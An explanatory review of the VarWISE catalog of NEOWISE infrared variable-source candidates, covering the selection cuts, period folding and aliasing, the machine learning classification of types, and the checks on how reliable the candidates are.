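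Paz's star with a possible white dwarf companion, 2MASS J01542169-5944445, may be an example. Its dips are sharp, so each probably lasts less than a quarter of the orbit. If so, the star would fail this test even though VARnet detected it.

However, the catalog contains many Algol-type binaries, including two published examples with only one visible eclipse per cycle. They may have passed the cut because their eclipses are unusually long, their readings scatter more than the uncertainties indicate, or the team's program differs from the published formula. The cut therefore probably removes many binaries with short eclipses, but not all of them.

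The search probably also missed slow, weak changes. Suppose a galaxy brightens steadily over ten years by 2σ, where σ is the uncertainty of a single reading. Its interquartile range would be only about 1.6σ, far below the threshold. But averaging the dozen readings from each visit would reduce the error to about 0.3σ, and the trend would be obvious. The interquartile range misses the trend because it does not depend on the order of the readings. Sokolovsky and colleagues, who compared 18 statistics, recommend combining it with a second measure that compares the overall scatter with the differences between consecutive readings. The VarWISE team calculates this second measure later, to sort candidates into types, but its published selection thresholds do not include it.

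The paper states that the final filter removes 110,904 sources brighter than W1 magnitude 7.5 because they saturate the detector, which means some pixels receive more light than they can record. Some of these sources are probably real variables, since pulsating giant stars are very bright in the infrared. The filter also keeps some sources that saturation may affect slightly, since its effect on W1 measurements begins at about magnitude 8.1, according to the WISE documentation on CATS, an online collection of astronomical catalogs.

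### What the network and the statistics each contributed

VARnet discarded about 416 million clusters, and its label for each remaining cluster determined which threshold applied. The confidence cutoff and the statistical thresholds then removed about 38 million more, though the team does not report how many each cut removed. The 1.9 million candidates in the catalog are the sources that passed both VARnet's classification and these cuts.

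Paz hoped VARnet would improve on simple methods like these statistical thresholds, but the thresholds remove much of the weak variability that VARnet may have found. So even if VARnet detects weak variability better than such methods, the finished catalog is poor evidence of it.

VARnet could still have improved the list by rejecting sources that have a wide spread of readings but don't look like real variables. *Machine learning search for variable stars* (2017) gives some reason to expect this. It reports that learned, non-linear combinations of variability statistics identified variables better than any single statistic or simple weighted sum of them.

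Paz and colleagues do not report how many of the 456 million clusters pass the statistical thresholds without VARnet, the number needed to measure its contribution. If it were 2.1 million, VARnet would have made little difference to the final list. If it were 20 million, VARnet and its confidence scores would have removed most of the false alarms that passed the thresholds. The comparison should be easy, because calculating an interquartile range takes very little computing.

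Kang and colleagues used conventional statistics, without a neural network, to select 8,256,042 variables in W1. They grouped sources by 12 statistics and average magnitude. Their total can't substitute for the missing number, because they used their own artifact filters and stacked images, which reach sources about 1.3 magnitudes fainter than single exposures do.

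## Finding periods and sorting the candidates into types

VARnet puts nearly all of the 1.9 million candidates into one group, continuous variables. The group includes pulsating stars, eclipsing binaries, young stars and active galaxies, which have little in common except that their brightness keeps changing. Paz and colleagues sort the candidates again into nine types, chosen mainly because they can be told apart in NEOWISE light curves.

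| Label | Type | What it covers | Usual light curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| cep | Cepheid | Classical and type II Cepheids, Delta Scuti stars | Sawtooth with a long period |
| rr | RR Lyrae star | The RRab and RRd subtypes | Sawtooth with a short period |
| lpv | Long-period variable | Mira, semi-regular and RV Tauri stars | Large, continuous changes, often with reddened light |
| ea | Algol-type eclipsing binary | Two well-separated stars | Steady between eclipses, period usually over a day |
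| ew | W Ursae Majoris-type eclipsing binary | Two stars that touch or nearly touch | Smooth, continuous changes, period usually under two days |
| yso | Young stellar object | Many kinds of protostar | Large, continuous changes, often with reddened light |
| agn | Active galactic nucleus | Quasars, Seyfert galaxies, blazars | Continuous, irregular changes |
| cv | Cataclysmic variable | Novae, other eruptive stars, outbursts of young stars | One outburst, not at a known galaxy |
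| sn | Supernova | Exploding stars, and stars torn apart by black holes | One outburst at a known galaxy |
| unclear | None | Objects that the program assigns to a type with a confidence below 0.4 | Any |

Some of the groupings are loose. Delta Scuti stars, which pulsate over hours, share a label with Cepheids, most of which take days or weeks. Stars that vary because dark spots rotate in and out of view have no label, since spots may make little difference at infrared wavelengths. Stars that a close companion has pulled into an egg shape also have no label. They look brighter from the side than from the end, so their light rises and falls smoothly as they orbit, and the team expects some of them to be labelled as W Ursae Majoris binaries.

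### Supernova or cataclysmic variable

The team classifies the transients, at most 73,490 of the candidates, by position alone. It labels a transient a supernova if it lies within 2 arcseconds of a probable galaxy or quasar listed in the Gaia satellite's third data release, and a cataclysmic variable otherwise. The team reasons that WISE can see very few individual stars beyond the Local Group (the Milky Way and its neighbors), so an outburst in a more distant galaxy is probably an exploding star.

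The rule needs no training examples, but it has only two possible outcomes. If the black hole in a galaxy's center flares up once in ten years, VARnet may classify the event as a transient, which the rule then labels a supernova. A galaxy like LEDA 340305, whose slow outburst Paz attributed to an active nucleus, could be mislabeled this way. This is probably the rule's most common error, because most of the supernova candidates the team later inspected looked like ordinary active nuclei.

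The opposite error occurs when the galaxy is missing from Gaia's lists. The team uses filtered versions of the lists that exclude the plane of the Milky Way, so the catalog has no supernova candidates there. An outburst in a galaxy behind the plane is classified as a cataclysmic variable by default.

A supernova far from its galaxy's center could also get the wrong label. Gaia's position for a galaxy normally marks the bright center, and at a distance of 100 million light-years, 2 arcseconds spans only about 1,000 light-years, while large galaxies are tens of thousands of light-years across. If NEOWISE recorded an explosion in an outer spiral arm as a separate source, the rule would not connect it with the galaxy.

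The team chose not to use the same Gaia lists to identify active galactic nuclei among the continuous variables, because WISE is good at finding active nuclei that nobody has cataloged.

### Folding a light curve

The other candidates, at least 1.84 million continuous variables, go through a search for periods. The method comes from Plavchan, Jura and colleagues (2007), in *Near-Infrared Variability in the 2MASS Calibration Fields*, whose authors include Kirkpatrick and Roc Cutri, both also authors of the VarWISE paper. It works as follows:

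1. Choose a trial period p, and calculate each reading's phase, which is how far through the cycle the star would be at that moment.
2. Arrange the readings by phase, and replace each with the average of all the readings within 5 percent of a cycle on either side. This is a smoothing window of 0.1.
3. Subtract the smoothed values from the original ones, square the differences and add them up.
4. Repeat for every trial period, and rank the results.

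The sum in the third step is

E(p) = Σᵢ (δᵢ − δ̄ᵢ)²

where δᵢ is the flux of a reading and δ̄ᵢ is its smoothed value. At the right period, neighboring readings have similar fluxes, so smoothing changes little and the error is small. At a wrong period, bright and faint readings are mixed together and the error is large.

The program converts each error to a z-score, the number of standard deviations by which it differs from the average error over all trial periods. A good period has a negative score by that definition, but the catalog gives good periods a positive significance, so the program presumably reverses the sign.

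This method assumes only that the folded curve is fairly smooth, whereas the widely used Lomb-Scargle method fits sine waves. NASA Exoplanet Archive's *Algorithms* describes it as slower to compute but equally good at detecting smooth waves and box-shaped dips, which suits a catalog that contains both Cepheids and eclipsing binaries.

A small invented example shows what folding can and can't establish. A star dims every third day, and a telescope measures it once a day for nine days, from day 0 to day 8:

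10.1, 9.9, 4.0, 10.0, 10.1, 4.1, 9.9, 10.0, 3.9

| Trial period | Days whose readings share a phase | Squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 days | 0, 3, 6 / 1, 4, 7 / 2, 5, 8 | 0.06 |
| 2 days | 0, 2, 4, 6, 8 / 1, 3, 5, 7 | 70.26 |
| 3 days | 0, 3, 6 / 1, 4, 7 / 2, 5, 8 | 0.06 |
| 4 days | 0, 4, 8 / 1, 5 / 2, 6 / 3, 7 | 59.85 |
| 6 days | 0, 6 / 1, 7 / 2, 8 / 3 / 4 / 5 | 0.03 |

The search easily rejects periods of 2 and 4 days, but 1.5 days fits exactly as well as the true period, and 6 days fits better. The 6-day period splits the readings into smaller groups, which leaves less scatter within each group, and a reading alone in its group adds no error.

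NEOWISE usually has about 200 readings, so at short trial periods each window holds about 20 and this advantage mostly disappears. But at trial periods of hundreds of days, all the readings from one visit have nearly the same phase. The 20 visits are then more like 20 readings, and a typical window contains only two or three visits.

### False periods from the six-month rhythm

The false period of 1.5 days comes from measuring the star only once a day. A star with a three-day period completes a third of its cycle between readings, and a star with a 1.5-day period completes two thirds. Moving two thirds of a cycle forward ends at the same point as moving one third backward, so both periods fit the daily readings.

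*QUEST Eclipsing Binaries and ELLISA* (2019), which describes a search for binaries from a telescope in Venezuela, gives a general formula for these false periods, or aliases:

1/Π = k/P + 1/p

Π is the false period, P is the true one, p is the interval between observations, and k is a simple whole number or fraction. In the example, with P = 3, p = 1 and k = −1, the formula gives 1/Π = 2/3, so Π = 1.5 days.

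For NEOWISE, the most important interval is the 182.6 days between visits. A long-period variable with a true period of 300 days has aliases at about 467 days (k = −1) and 114 days (k = 1). A visit lasts a few days at most, too short for such a star to change much, so the readings within it do little to help identify which of the three periods is correct.

The same effect matters little when classifying stars with short periods. A half-day period has an alias only two minutes shorter, and mistaking the alias for the true period would ruin a prediction of the star's next eclipse but hardly affect the type assigned to it.

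Slow changes that don't repeat can also produce an apparent period. Suppose a galaxy brightens steadily for ten years. With a trial period of 192 days, each visit falls about a twentieth of a cycle earlier than the one before, so the 20 visits spread once around the cycle in order. The ten-year trend then forms a smooth ramp that looks like a pattern repeating every 192 days. The search can't list the real timescale because its longest trial period is 999 days. The team suspects that the observing schedule produced the periods of a minority of the Cepheid candidates they inspected, those with periods close to six months or a year.

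*Infrared Variability of Carbon Stars in the LMC Observed with NEOWISE-R* (2025) compares WISE periods for pulsating stars in a neighboring galaxy with those from OGLE-III, a ground-based survey. The periods tend to disagree more when one of them is near a multiple of six months. That study used the Lomb-Scargle method, but a different measure of fit wouldn't fill the gaps in the telescope's observations. *Period estimation for sparsely-sampled quasi-periodic light curves applied to Miras* (2016) reports the same problem with yearly gaps. In some of its simulated light curves, an alias fits better than the true period.

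### Half and double periods

Eclipsing binaries add another ambiguity because they dim twice in each orbit. If the two stars are alike, the two eclipses look the same, and folding the light curve on half the orbital period lays one over the other. Petrosky, Hwang and colleagues (2020), in *Variability, periodicity and contact binaries in WISE*, searched about 450,000 WISE light curves with a different method. For about 89 percent of the periodic stars that were also in an earlier WISE catalog, they found a period half the published one, as they expected for a sample made up mostly of close binaries.

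The method used for VarWISE can also give a period that is too long. The NASA Exoplanet Archive warns that it is particularly sensitive to whole-number multiples of the true period, as in the six-day fit above. If a binary's two eclipses are identical, any multiple of half the orbital period gives a smooth curve, including one and a half orbits. This probably explains why the true period of some binaries the team inspected was two thirds of a listed one.

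Doubling the period can change what an object appears to be. Plavchan and colleagues found a small red star whose light dips every 0.8822 days. If every dip is the same eclipse, an unseen companion, possibly the size of Jupiter, passes in front of the star once per orbit. If the dips come from two similar stars taking turns eclipsing each other, the orbital period is 1.7644 days. The brightness measurements fit both explanations, so the team needed to measure the star's motion to choose between them.

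VarWISE lists two periods for each object. After finding the best one, the program ignores every trial period within 12.5 percent of it, so that the second is not just a slight variation on the first. If the best period is 0.5 days, for example, the second must be below about 0.44 or above about 0.57 days. For Algol-type binaries, the two usually differ by a factor of two. When they do, one of them is often right, but it isn't always clear which. A catalog column flags periods likely to be aliases.

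### Gaps between the trial periods

The 441,300 trial periods are spread very unevenly. If a trial period is slightly wrong, the folded cycles drift out of alignment over the years, and the drift is much faster for short periods because the star completes more cycles. The last column of the table below gives the drift, in cycles, over an assumed 3,500 days between the first and last readings. It is calculated for a star at the short-period end of each range whose period falls halfway between two trial values.

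| Range (days) | Step (days) | Trial periods | Largest drift (cycles) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 to 5 | 0.000025 | 196,000 | 4.4 |
| 5 to 15 | 0.00005 | 200,000 | 0.004 |
| 15 to 30 | 0.0005 | 30,000 | 0.004 |
| 30 to 100 | 0.005 | 14,000 | 0.01 |
| 100 to 500 | 0.5 | 800 | 0.09 |
| 500 to 1,000 | 1 | 500 | 0.007 |

A drift of a hundredth of a cycle is harmless, but a drift of a whole cycle smears an eclipse across the entire folded curve. Petrosky and colleagues accept a period only if its uncertainty would cause a drift of less than 0.2 cycles. A period from the VarWISE grid is certain to meet this limit only if it is longer than about 0.47 days, and many W Ursae Majoris binaries and some RR Lyrae stars have shorter periods.

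The drift varies with period because VarWISE's trial periods are equally spaced. Petrosky and colleagues instead used equal steps in frequency, 0.0001 cycles per day, which give the same drift at every period. That spacing would cover the whole VarWISE range with about 100,000 trials and keep the drift below 0.18 cycles. VarWISE uses 200,000 trials for periods between 5 and 15 days, where about 1,300 would have been enough.

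The search still finds some short-period stars despite the gaps in the grid. Paz and colleagues show well-folded binaries with periods as short as 0.2 days. A trial period may fall close to the true one, or to an alias that folds almost as well, and multiples of the true period are easier to hit because the drift is slower there. But the grid probably makes some periods below half a day less accurate and less significant than the data would allow. Petrosky and colleagues reduced this problem with a second, finer search around the best period, a step the VarWISE paper does not mention.

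### How the program learns the types

To assign the seven remaining types, the team trained a program called XGBoost on variable objects whose types astronomers had already determined. It combines many decision trees. Each tree is a series of yes-or-no tests, such as whether the period is below one day, and every path through the tests ends in a number. Training builds the trees one after another:

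1. Give every training object the same starting score for each type, and convert the scores to confidences that add up to 1.
2. Compare the confidences with the correct answers. With seven types, each starts at 0.14, so the error is 0.86 for the correct type and −0.14 for each of the others.
3. For each type, build a small tree that predicts these errors from the objects' measured features.
4. Add part of each prediction to the scores, and recalculate the confidences.
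5. Build new trees to predict the errors that remain, and continue until further trees stop helping.

The table below follows a hypothetical W Ursae Majoris binary through two rounds of classification. In the first, its short period raises its scores for two types, W Ursae Majoris binary and RR Lyrae star. In the second, the symmetry of its light curve distinguishes between them.

| Stage | Score for ew | Score for rr | Score for each other type | Confidence in ew |
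|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.14 |
| After the first round | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 | 0.26 |
| After the second round | 2.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.65 |

If training stopped after the first round, this star would count as "unclear" because its highest confidence would be below 0.4. Real models normally use many more rounds, with smaller changes in each.

Paz and colleagues chose decision trees because trees handle very different kinds of features, such as a period in days and a ratio between two wave heights. They also note that XGBoost works well when some types have far fewer examples than others.

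### What the program measures

XGBoost receives 32 features for each object:

| Group | Number | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| Colors | 6 | Brightness in three other WISE bands and three 2MASS bands, each compared with W1 |
| Periods | 4 | The two best periods and their significance |
| Flux statistics | 11 | Measures of how widely and how unevenly the readings spread, including one that depends on their order |
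| Uncertainties | 3 | The typical measurement error, its variation, and the spread of the readings compared with it |
| Image fit | 2 | How well the source matches a single point of light |
| Shape | 6 | Results of fitting four sine waves to the folded light curve |

The shape features come from a Fourier series, a sum of waves that fit one, two, three and four times into the cycle:

F(x) = a₀ + Σₖ aₖ sin(2πkx + φₖ), for k = 1 to 4

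where x is the phase, aₖ is the height of each wave and φₖ is its starting point. For a pure sine wave, only a₁ differs from zero. Sharp features need the faster waves too. If a star has one box-shaped eclipse that lasts a tenth of the cycle, a₄ is about 77 percent as large as a₁. The ratio of the two therefore helps to separate Algol-type binaries from stars that vary smoothly.

The combination φ₂ − 2φ₁ measures whether the light curve is lopsided, as it is for a star that brightens quickly and fades slowly. Its value doesn't depend on where the program starts the cycle.

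*Wide-field Infrared Survey Explorer (WISE) Catalog of Periodic Variable Stars* (2018), one of the catalogs used for training, notes that pulsating stars have more symmetric light curves in the infrared than in visible light, which makes RR Lyrae stars harder to distinguish from eclipsing binaries. It uses the RR Lyrae label only for clearly lopsided curves and puts doubtful cases in a mixed class.

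All the shape features depend on the period, so if the program folds a light curve on the wrong period, it measures the wrong shape. Period is also one of the main differences between RR Lyrae stars, which usually repeat in less than a day, and Cepheids. An alias can therefore lead to the wrong type even when the object really varies.

### Distances, spectra and dust

A star's distance and apparent brightness together give its true brightness, which easily separates a giant from an ordinary star. A spectrum could settle many of the remaining cases. Paz and colleagues left out Gaia distances and optical spectra because visible-light surveys do not have them for every infrared source. A program trained with distances would learn to rely on them, and might then do badly on the objects that dust hides from Gaia, which are the ones that make an infrared survey worthwhile.

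The features they kept have a milder form of the same problem. Three of the six colors need a detection in 2MASS, and an object behind enough dust is too faint for that survey to detect at its shorter wavelengths. The program then can't use those colors for that object.

Dust also makes objects look redder, so a Cepheid behind a thick cloud could have the colors of a young star or a long-period variable, types that the program learns to associate with reddened light. The 2018 WISE catalog relied on periods, light-curve shapes and a test for excess infrared light because many of its stars were reddened and their true colors were unknown.

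### Training on known variables

The team collected 910,697 known variables for training by matching its detections to published catalogs, again within 2 arcseconds. Most of the catalogs come from two optical surveys, Gaia and the Zwicky Transient Facility. The number of known variables also affects how many of the candidates can be new.

Matching by position can mislabel some of the light curves used to train the program. NEOWISE may blend several stars that Gaia detects separately, or a known variable may happen to lie beside a false detection. The team used quality checks to remove the worst of these examples.

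They tested the program on 113,840 other known variables and report a macro-averaged F1 score of 0.95. For each type, the F1 score combines the share of the program's labels that are right with the share of that type's objects that it finds. The average gives each type equal weight, as in Paz's test of VARnet. This result is strong evidence that the program can sort well-studied variables. The test set is nearly 500 times as large as VARnet's, so chance has little effect on the score.

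But the test objects come from the same distribution as the training objects, unlike the catalog's candidates. Paz and colleagues warn that a strong score on such a set does not guarantee good results on other kinds of objects, such as rare phenomena that are poorly represented at optical wavelengths. A young star deep inside a dust cloud may never have appeared in a Gaia catalog, so the program has to classify it by its resemblance to young stars that Gaia could see. The score contains almost no information about how well that works.

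The 2018 WISE catalog helps somewhat, because its stars were selected in the infrared and many lie in the plane of the Milky Way. But it has only 50,282 stars, which would make up less than 6 percent of the training set even if all of them were included. It also provides examples only of Cepheids, RR Lyrae stars and the two kinds of eclipsing binary, not of young stars.

How often a label is correct also depends on the mix of types, just as VARnet's reliability depended on the rarity of real variables. According to Paz and colleagues, the proportions in the training set reflect their choice of catalogs, not how common each type is in NEOWISE data. If the program correctly labels 95 percent of Cepheids but also labels 1 percent of long-period variables as Cepheids, and there are 50 long-period variables for every Cepheid, about a third of its Cepheid labels will be wrong.

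The score also can't show whether a candidate varies at all, because every training object was a known variable and none of the seven types means "constant". If a blended pair of steady stars passes the earlier cuts, the program can only assign it the type it most resembles or, if no type reaches a confidence of 0.4, label it unclear. IRSA's *VarWISE Catalog Definitions* recommends using only types with a confidence of 0.9 or higher.

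Astronomers have known about the bias toward optically known stars for years. *Automated Classification of Periodic Variable Stars* (2014) describes an earlier program for WISE data that was also trained on variables found in optical surveys. The paper proposes correcting for the bias with active learning, in which the program selects the objects whose types would improve its classifications most, and astronomers classify these and add them to the training set. For VarWISE, that would mean making new observations of some of the dustiest candidates and retraining the program.

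## How many of the candidates are real

Paz and colleagues released their candidates as two lists with the same columns. The Extended Catalog contains all 1,918,082 objects, and the Pure Catalog contains the 457,080 (about 24 percent) that meet stricter criteria. The columns give each object's position, its predicted type and the program's confidence in it, two possible periods, how much its brightness changes in W1 and W2, its brightnesses from AllWISE, 2MASS and Gaia, and its type in SIMBAD, if there is one.

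A third product, the Associations Table, links each candidate to the rows of the single-exposure table that make up its light curve. Searching the archive around a candidate's position could return a different set of detections, perhaps including some from a neighboring star. With the Associations Table, an astronomer can rebuild the same cluster of detections and examine measurements that were not part of VARnet's input, such as the W2 readings and each detection's position.

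### Getting into the Pure Catalog

Three of the criteria use a ratio that compares the spread of an object's readings with their typical error:

variability ratio = (F₉₅ − F₅) / median σ

F₉₅ and F₅ are the 95th and 5th percentiles of the fluxes, and σ is the uncertainty of each flux. For a steady source with accurate uncertainties, noise alone gives a ratio of about 3.3.

| Criterion | Objects it applies to |
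|---|---|
| No sign of blending with another source | All |
| No sign of an afterimage from a bright star | All |
| Variability ratio above 5 | All |
| Confidence in the type above 0.8, or variability ratio above 10 | All |
| Period significance above 12.5 | Both kinds of eclipsing binary, RR Lyrae stars, Cepheids |
| Variability ratio above 7 | Long-period variables |

Long-period variables don't have to pass the period test because NEOWISE's schedule makes many of them difficult or impossible to fold.

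An imaginary candidate has 5th and 95th percentile fluxes of 0.420 and 0.556 millijanskys and a median uncertainty of 0.020, so its variability ratio is (0.556 − 0.420) / 0.020 = 6.8. The program labels it a W Ursae Majoris binary with a confidence of 0.86, its period significance is 14, and neither warning flag is set. It meets every criterion that applies to it. The table shows how small changes would affect the outcome.

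| Change to the candidate | In the Pure Catalog? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| None | Yes | It meets all the criteria |
| Confidence of 0.72 | No | The ratio is too low to make up for it |
| Confidence of 0.72 and a ratio of 11 | Yes | A ratio above 10 makes up for low confidence |
| Period significance of 9 | No | A binary needs more than 12.5 |
| Period significance of 9, labeled a young star | Yes | Young stars have no period test |
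| Labeled a long-period variable | No | The ratio must be above 7 |

"Pure" therefore refers more to variability than to type. An object that varies strongly enough can enter the catalog even if the program labels its type "unclear". The published criteria also omit the column that flags likely false periods, although the team lists it among the columns it used to create the catalog.

The minimum ratio of 5 should remove very few continuous variables. If the uncertainties are accurate, a source that passed the earlier interquartile test almost always has a ratio of at least 5.5. The limit removes short outbursts much more often. If a source is bright in fewer than 5 percent of its readings, the 95th percentile falls among the normal readings and the ratio stays below 5, however bright the outburst was. A single visit supplies about 5 percent of the readings, so many outbursts seen during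 only one visit can't qualify.

Paz and colleagues do not explain how they calculated the flags for blending and afterimages. The team found both problems in the Pure Catalog, so the flags miss some cases.

### What the team found by looking

Paz and colleagues inspected 1,365 objects from the Pure Catalog, between 81 and 262 of each type, to check its reliability. They chose only objects with no variable type in SIMBAD. About half of the Pure Catalog's objects are known variables, so this was a harder test than sampling the whole catalog would have been.

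| Type | Objects inspected | False or doubtful variability | What the team concluded about the type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algol-type (detached) eclipsing binary | 262 | 0 | All 262 are eclipsing; 27 may be closer to the W Ursae Majoris type |
| W Ursae Majoris (contact) binary | 110 | 0 | 107 are probably right; 3 vary on two timescales |
| RR Lyrae star | 117 | 2 | 115 are periodic; a few may be W Ursae Majoris binaries |
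| Cepheid | 229 | 0 | 187 have sound periods; 42 have periods close to six months or a year |
| Long-period variable | 121 | 3 | 24 are truly periodic; 94 are non-periodic |
| Cataclysmic variable | 149 | 6 | 137 look right; 6 are probably active galaxies or supernovae |
| Young star | 81 | 4 | 69 are solid and 8 likely |
| Active galaxy | 84 | 0 | 67 are solid and 13 likely; 3 look like young stars and 1 like a pulsating star |
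| Supernova | 212 | 0 | 18 are solid; 75 are possible; most of the other 119 are ordinary active galaxies |

Only 15 of the 1,365 sampled objects, about 1 percent, look like false or doubtful variables. But this figure gives too much weight to rare types, because the samples are of similar size however common each type is.

The team's sampling method makes it possible to estimate how common each type is. The long-period sample contains every object of that type whose name includes "0.66". The names are built from coordinates, and this string should occur in about one name in a thousand, so 121 matches imply roughly 121,000 long-period candidates without a SIMBAD type. The same reasoning gives about 84,000 active galaxies. The RR Lyrae sample contains every candidate with a 7 in its best period. About half of all RR Lyrae candidates should meet that condition, so there are only about 230 in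 total. Adding similar estimates for the other types gives about 248,000 objects, reasonably close to the true total of about 228,000.

Long-period variables and active galaxies therefore make up more than four fifths of these objects. Weighting each type by its estimated size gives a false-positive rate of slightly under 2 percent. The samples are small, so the true rate could be around 5 percent. It could also be higher because the team that built the catalog judged the objects itself, mostly from the same light curves, and may have accepted some false variables that look convincing.

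The accuracy of the type labels varies much more. For W Ursae Majoris binaries, young stars and active galaxies, at least 95 percent of the labels look right or likely, in line with the classifier's score of 0.95 on known variables. Only 8 percent of the supernova labels are solid, and Paz and colleagues think that most of the 75 possible supernovae are also ordinary active galaxies. Nearly all of these objects do vary, but they were mislabeled because a simple rule classified any outburst in a known galaxy as a supernova.

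The label "long-period variable" is too vague to be simply right or wrong. It officially includes semi-regular stars, and some of the 94 non-periodic objects are probably semi-regular or irregular variables. Three of the 24 periodic objects may be eclipsing binaries. Anyone who needs Mira stars with reliable periods would have to discard most of the sample.

The Cepheid sample probably exaggerates the problem of false periods. The team selected candidates whose best period contained the digit 8. All the false periods close to half a year contain an 8, as does every period from 180 to 189 days, but fewer than half of the shorter periods do. Candidates with six-month periods were therefore more likely than others to be selected.

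For objects that are periodic, the catalog's periods are useful but not always right. The true period matched or was very close to one of the two listed for 241 of the 262 Algol-type binaries, 96 of the 115 periodic RR Lyrae candidates and 77 of the 110 W Ursae Majoris candidates. In almost every other case, the true period was a simple multiple or fraction of a listed one.

### A check with Gaia's distances

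The classifier did not use distances, so Gaia's distance measurements provide a partly independent test of the types it assigned. Paz and colleagues used them to calculate the true brightness of Pure Catalog objects, corrected for intervening dust, and plotted it against color. Different types of stars occupy different parts of this plot.

The RR Lyrae candidates form a tight group where known RR Lyrae stars lie, and the Cepheid candidates are brighter, as they should be. Many of the eclipsing binary candidates lie among ordinary stars. The long-period candidates split into two groups. One consists of very luminous, cool giants, as expected. The other lies where less luminous giants would appear if the dust correction were too small, and the team suspects that many stars in this group are semi-regular or irregular variables.

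The diagram includes only objects that Gaia measured well, so it can't be used to test the labels of the objects most deeply hidden by dust. The classifier also had the fewest training examples for these objects.

Some young stars must also have been mislabeled as active galaxies, because candidates with that label cluster in known star-forming regions of the Milky Way, where distant galaxies would not. For a cleaner sample of galaxies, Paz and colleagues advise leaving out the plane of the Milky Way, its companion galaxies the Magellanic Clouds, and the regions around Orion and Rho Ophiuchi.

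### The 1.46 million objects outside the Pure Catalog

Paz and colleagues report no comparable inspection of the other 1,461,002 objects in the Extended Catalog. Each failed at least one of the Pure criteria, but this doesn't mean it is false. A real pulsating star can fail because the program found a poor period, and a real young star because its type is uncertain.

Two signs suggest that the objects outside the Pure Catalog are less reliable. First, SIMBAD already lists half of the Pure Catalog as variable, but only 8 percent of the remainder. Part of this difference may come from fainter or dustier sources that earlier surveys couldn't study. Second, RR Lyrae is the second most common label in the Extended Catalog but isn't among the four most common in the Pure Catalog. RR Lyrae stars repeat regularly, so good data should easily yield a convincing period. Gaps in the grid of trial periods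 may have spoiled the folding for some of them, but many others probably have the wrong label or do not vary.

Roughly 570,000 candidates, or 30 percent of the Extended Catalog, have some evidence behind them beyond the automated search. This count assumes that all the SIMBAD matches are real, along with 98 percent of the other objects in the Pure Catalog. The remaining 1.35 million may include many real variables, but the paper gives no measured error rate for them.

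### Why steady sources can seem to change

Blending is probably the most common cause of false variability. A steady star might have a steady neighbor 6 arcseconds away and a tenth as bright. In a sharp exposure, the software may measure the brighter star alone. In a slightly blurred one, it may include the neighbor's light, which raises the reading by 10 percent and shifts the measured position about half an arcsecond toward the neighbor. DBSCAN would still put both readings in one cluster, so the star would appear to vary. The two doubtful RR Lyrae candidates probably have this problem. Both lie in the plane of the Milky Way, and Gaia resolves several stars where NEOWISE detects one.

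The shift in position can reveal such cases. *Investigating Variability in Long-lived Protoplanetary Disks (>10 Myr) using NEOWISE* (2026) requires a scatter of at most 0.3 arcseconds in a source's distance from its catalog position. The test also rejects many faint or saturated sources, whose positions are less stable. Astronomers could use the Associations Table to apply the same test to every VarWISE candidate.

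Bright stars cause two other kinds of error. A bright star can leave a faint afterimage on the detector pixels it struck. The telescope has moved by the next exposure, so the afterimage lands on a different part of the sky and can add light to any source there. A diffraction spike can also fall across a source in some exposures but not in others. IPAC's software flags most of these cases, but the team found a false young star beside a long spike that the software had missed, and unflagged spikes or afterimages also affected some of the six false cataclysmic variables.

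The remaining three false young stars, like all three false long-period variables, lie near the edges of bright nebulae, where IPAC's software can make a source look much fainter than it is. Nobody had described this error before. The error is particularly troublesome because young stars are common in nebulae and often fade irregularly. Paz and colleagues advise anyone studying such regions to check for it.

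*WISE-VAULT* (2026), a study of active galaxies, adds scattered moonlight and poor image quality to the list. The VarWISE paper describes a filter for poor exposures but none specifically for moonlight.

A source that brightens and fades in both W1 and W2 is more likely to be a real variable, because random errors in the two bands are independent. Kim, Son and colleagues (2026), in *A Catalog of Mid-infrared Variable Sources in the Ecliptic Poles*, used the correlation between the bands as one of their tests when they searched the polar regions, which include the small areas that VarWISE leaves out. They found 2,764 variables around the north pole and 27,581 around the south pole. The correlation test is weaker against moonlight, blends and nebulae, which can disturb both bands at once.

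Image subtraction deals with blends more directly. *Fifteen years of the variable infrared sky with the WISE Transients Project* cites VarWISE among the searches based on lists of detected sources, and argues that blending limits such searches. The project instead subtracts a reference image from each later image of the same field. Steady stars cancel out even if they overlap, and a star that has changed leaves a bright or dark spot. The project's public list contains about 50 million detections from about 18.33 million separate sources. Some of these sources are fast-moving stars or light echoes (reflections of old outbursts off dust) rather than stars or galaxies that vary in place.

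Comparing the two lists would be a good next test of VarWISE, especially for slow variables such as active galaxies and long-period stars. It would work less well for RR Lyrae stars and close binaries, because the project stacks each visit's exposures before subtracting, which averages out most brightness changes that happen over hours.

### Some of the finds

The most regular objects in the catalog are also the easiest to trust. VarWISE J185504.63+063236.9 is an eclipsing binary whose two stars follow a highly elongated orbit. In a circular orbit, the second eclipse comes exactly halfway between two occurrences of the first. In an elongated one, the stars move faster when they are close together, so the eclipses are usually unevenly spaced. For a moderately elongated orbit that we see nearly edge-on,

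φ₂ − 0.5 ≈ (2/π) × e cos ω

where φ₂ is the phase of the second eclipse, e is the eccentricity (0 for a circle), and ω describes the orbit's orientation. A second eclipse at phase 0.70, for instance, would mean an eccentricity of at least about 0.3. Blending or a processing error is very unlikely to produce two sharp dips that return on such a schedule for ten years. Paz and colleagues show two more uneven pairs of eclipses, one from an equally striking system and one from an orbit that is only moderately elongated.

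VarWISE J180414.35+675412.5 is harder to explain. Its two stars orbit each other in just over five hours, but the light also rises and falls every 14 to 18 days, in a pattern that changes from cycle to cycle. Paz and colleagues do not identify the cause of this slower variation. They could see it because the system lies only about 1.4 degrees from the north ecliptic pole, where NEOWISE visits last about a month, long enough to follow roughly two of the slower cycles. Near the ecliptic, a visit of a few days would have covered only part of one.

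One of the objects mislabeled as active galaxies appears to be a single pulsating star in the Andromeda galaxy, about 2.5 million light-years away.

### What it takes to confirm a candidate

The VarWISE paper was published in a journal in June 2026, and there seems to be no published study yet that confirms or corrects a set of its candidates. Later papers cite it as an earlier search but use objects from other catalogs. They show how much work it takes to confirm a candidate.

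Objects flagged automatically still need to be checked. *(LRDs)²* (2026) applied statistical tests to the WISE light curves of 27 compact red galaxies and flagged three as possible variables. All three flags looked statistically significant, but only one object remained convincing after a check of the data quality. It had faded steadily by about 0.009 magnitudes a year in W1 for some 14 years. Three objects are too few to give an error rate for VarWISE, and at least one of the doubtful ones is too faint for single exposures.

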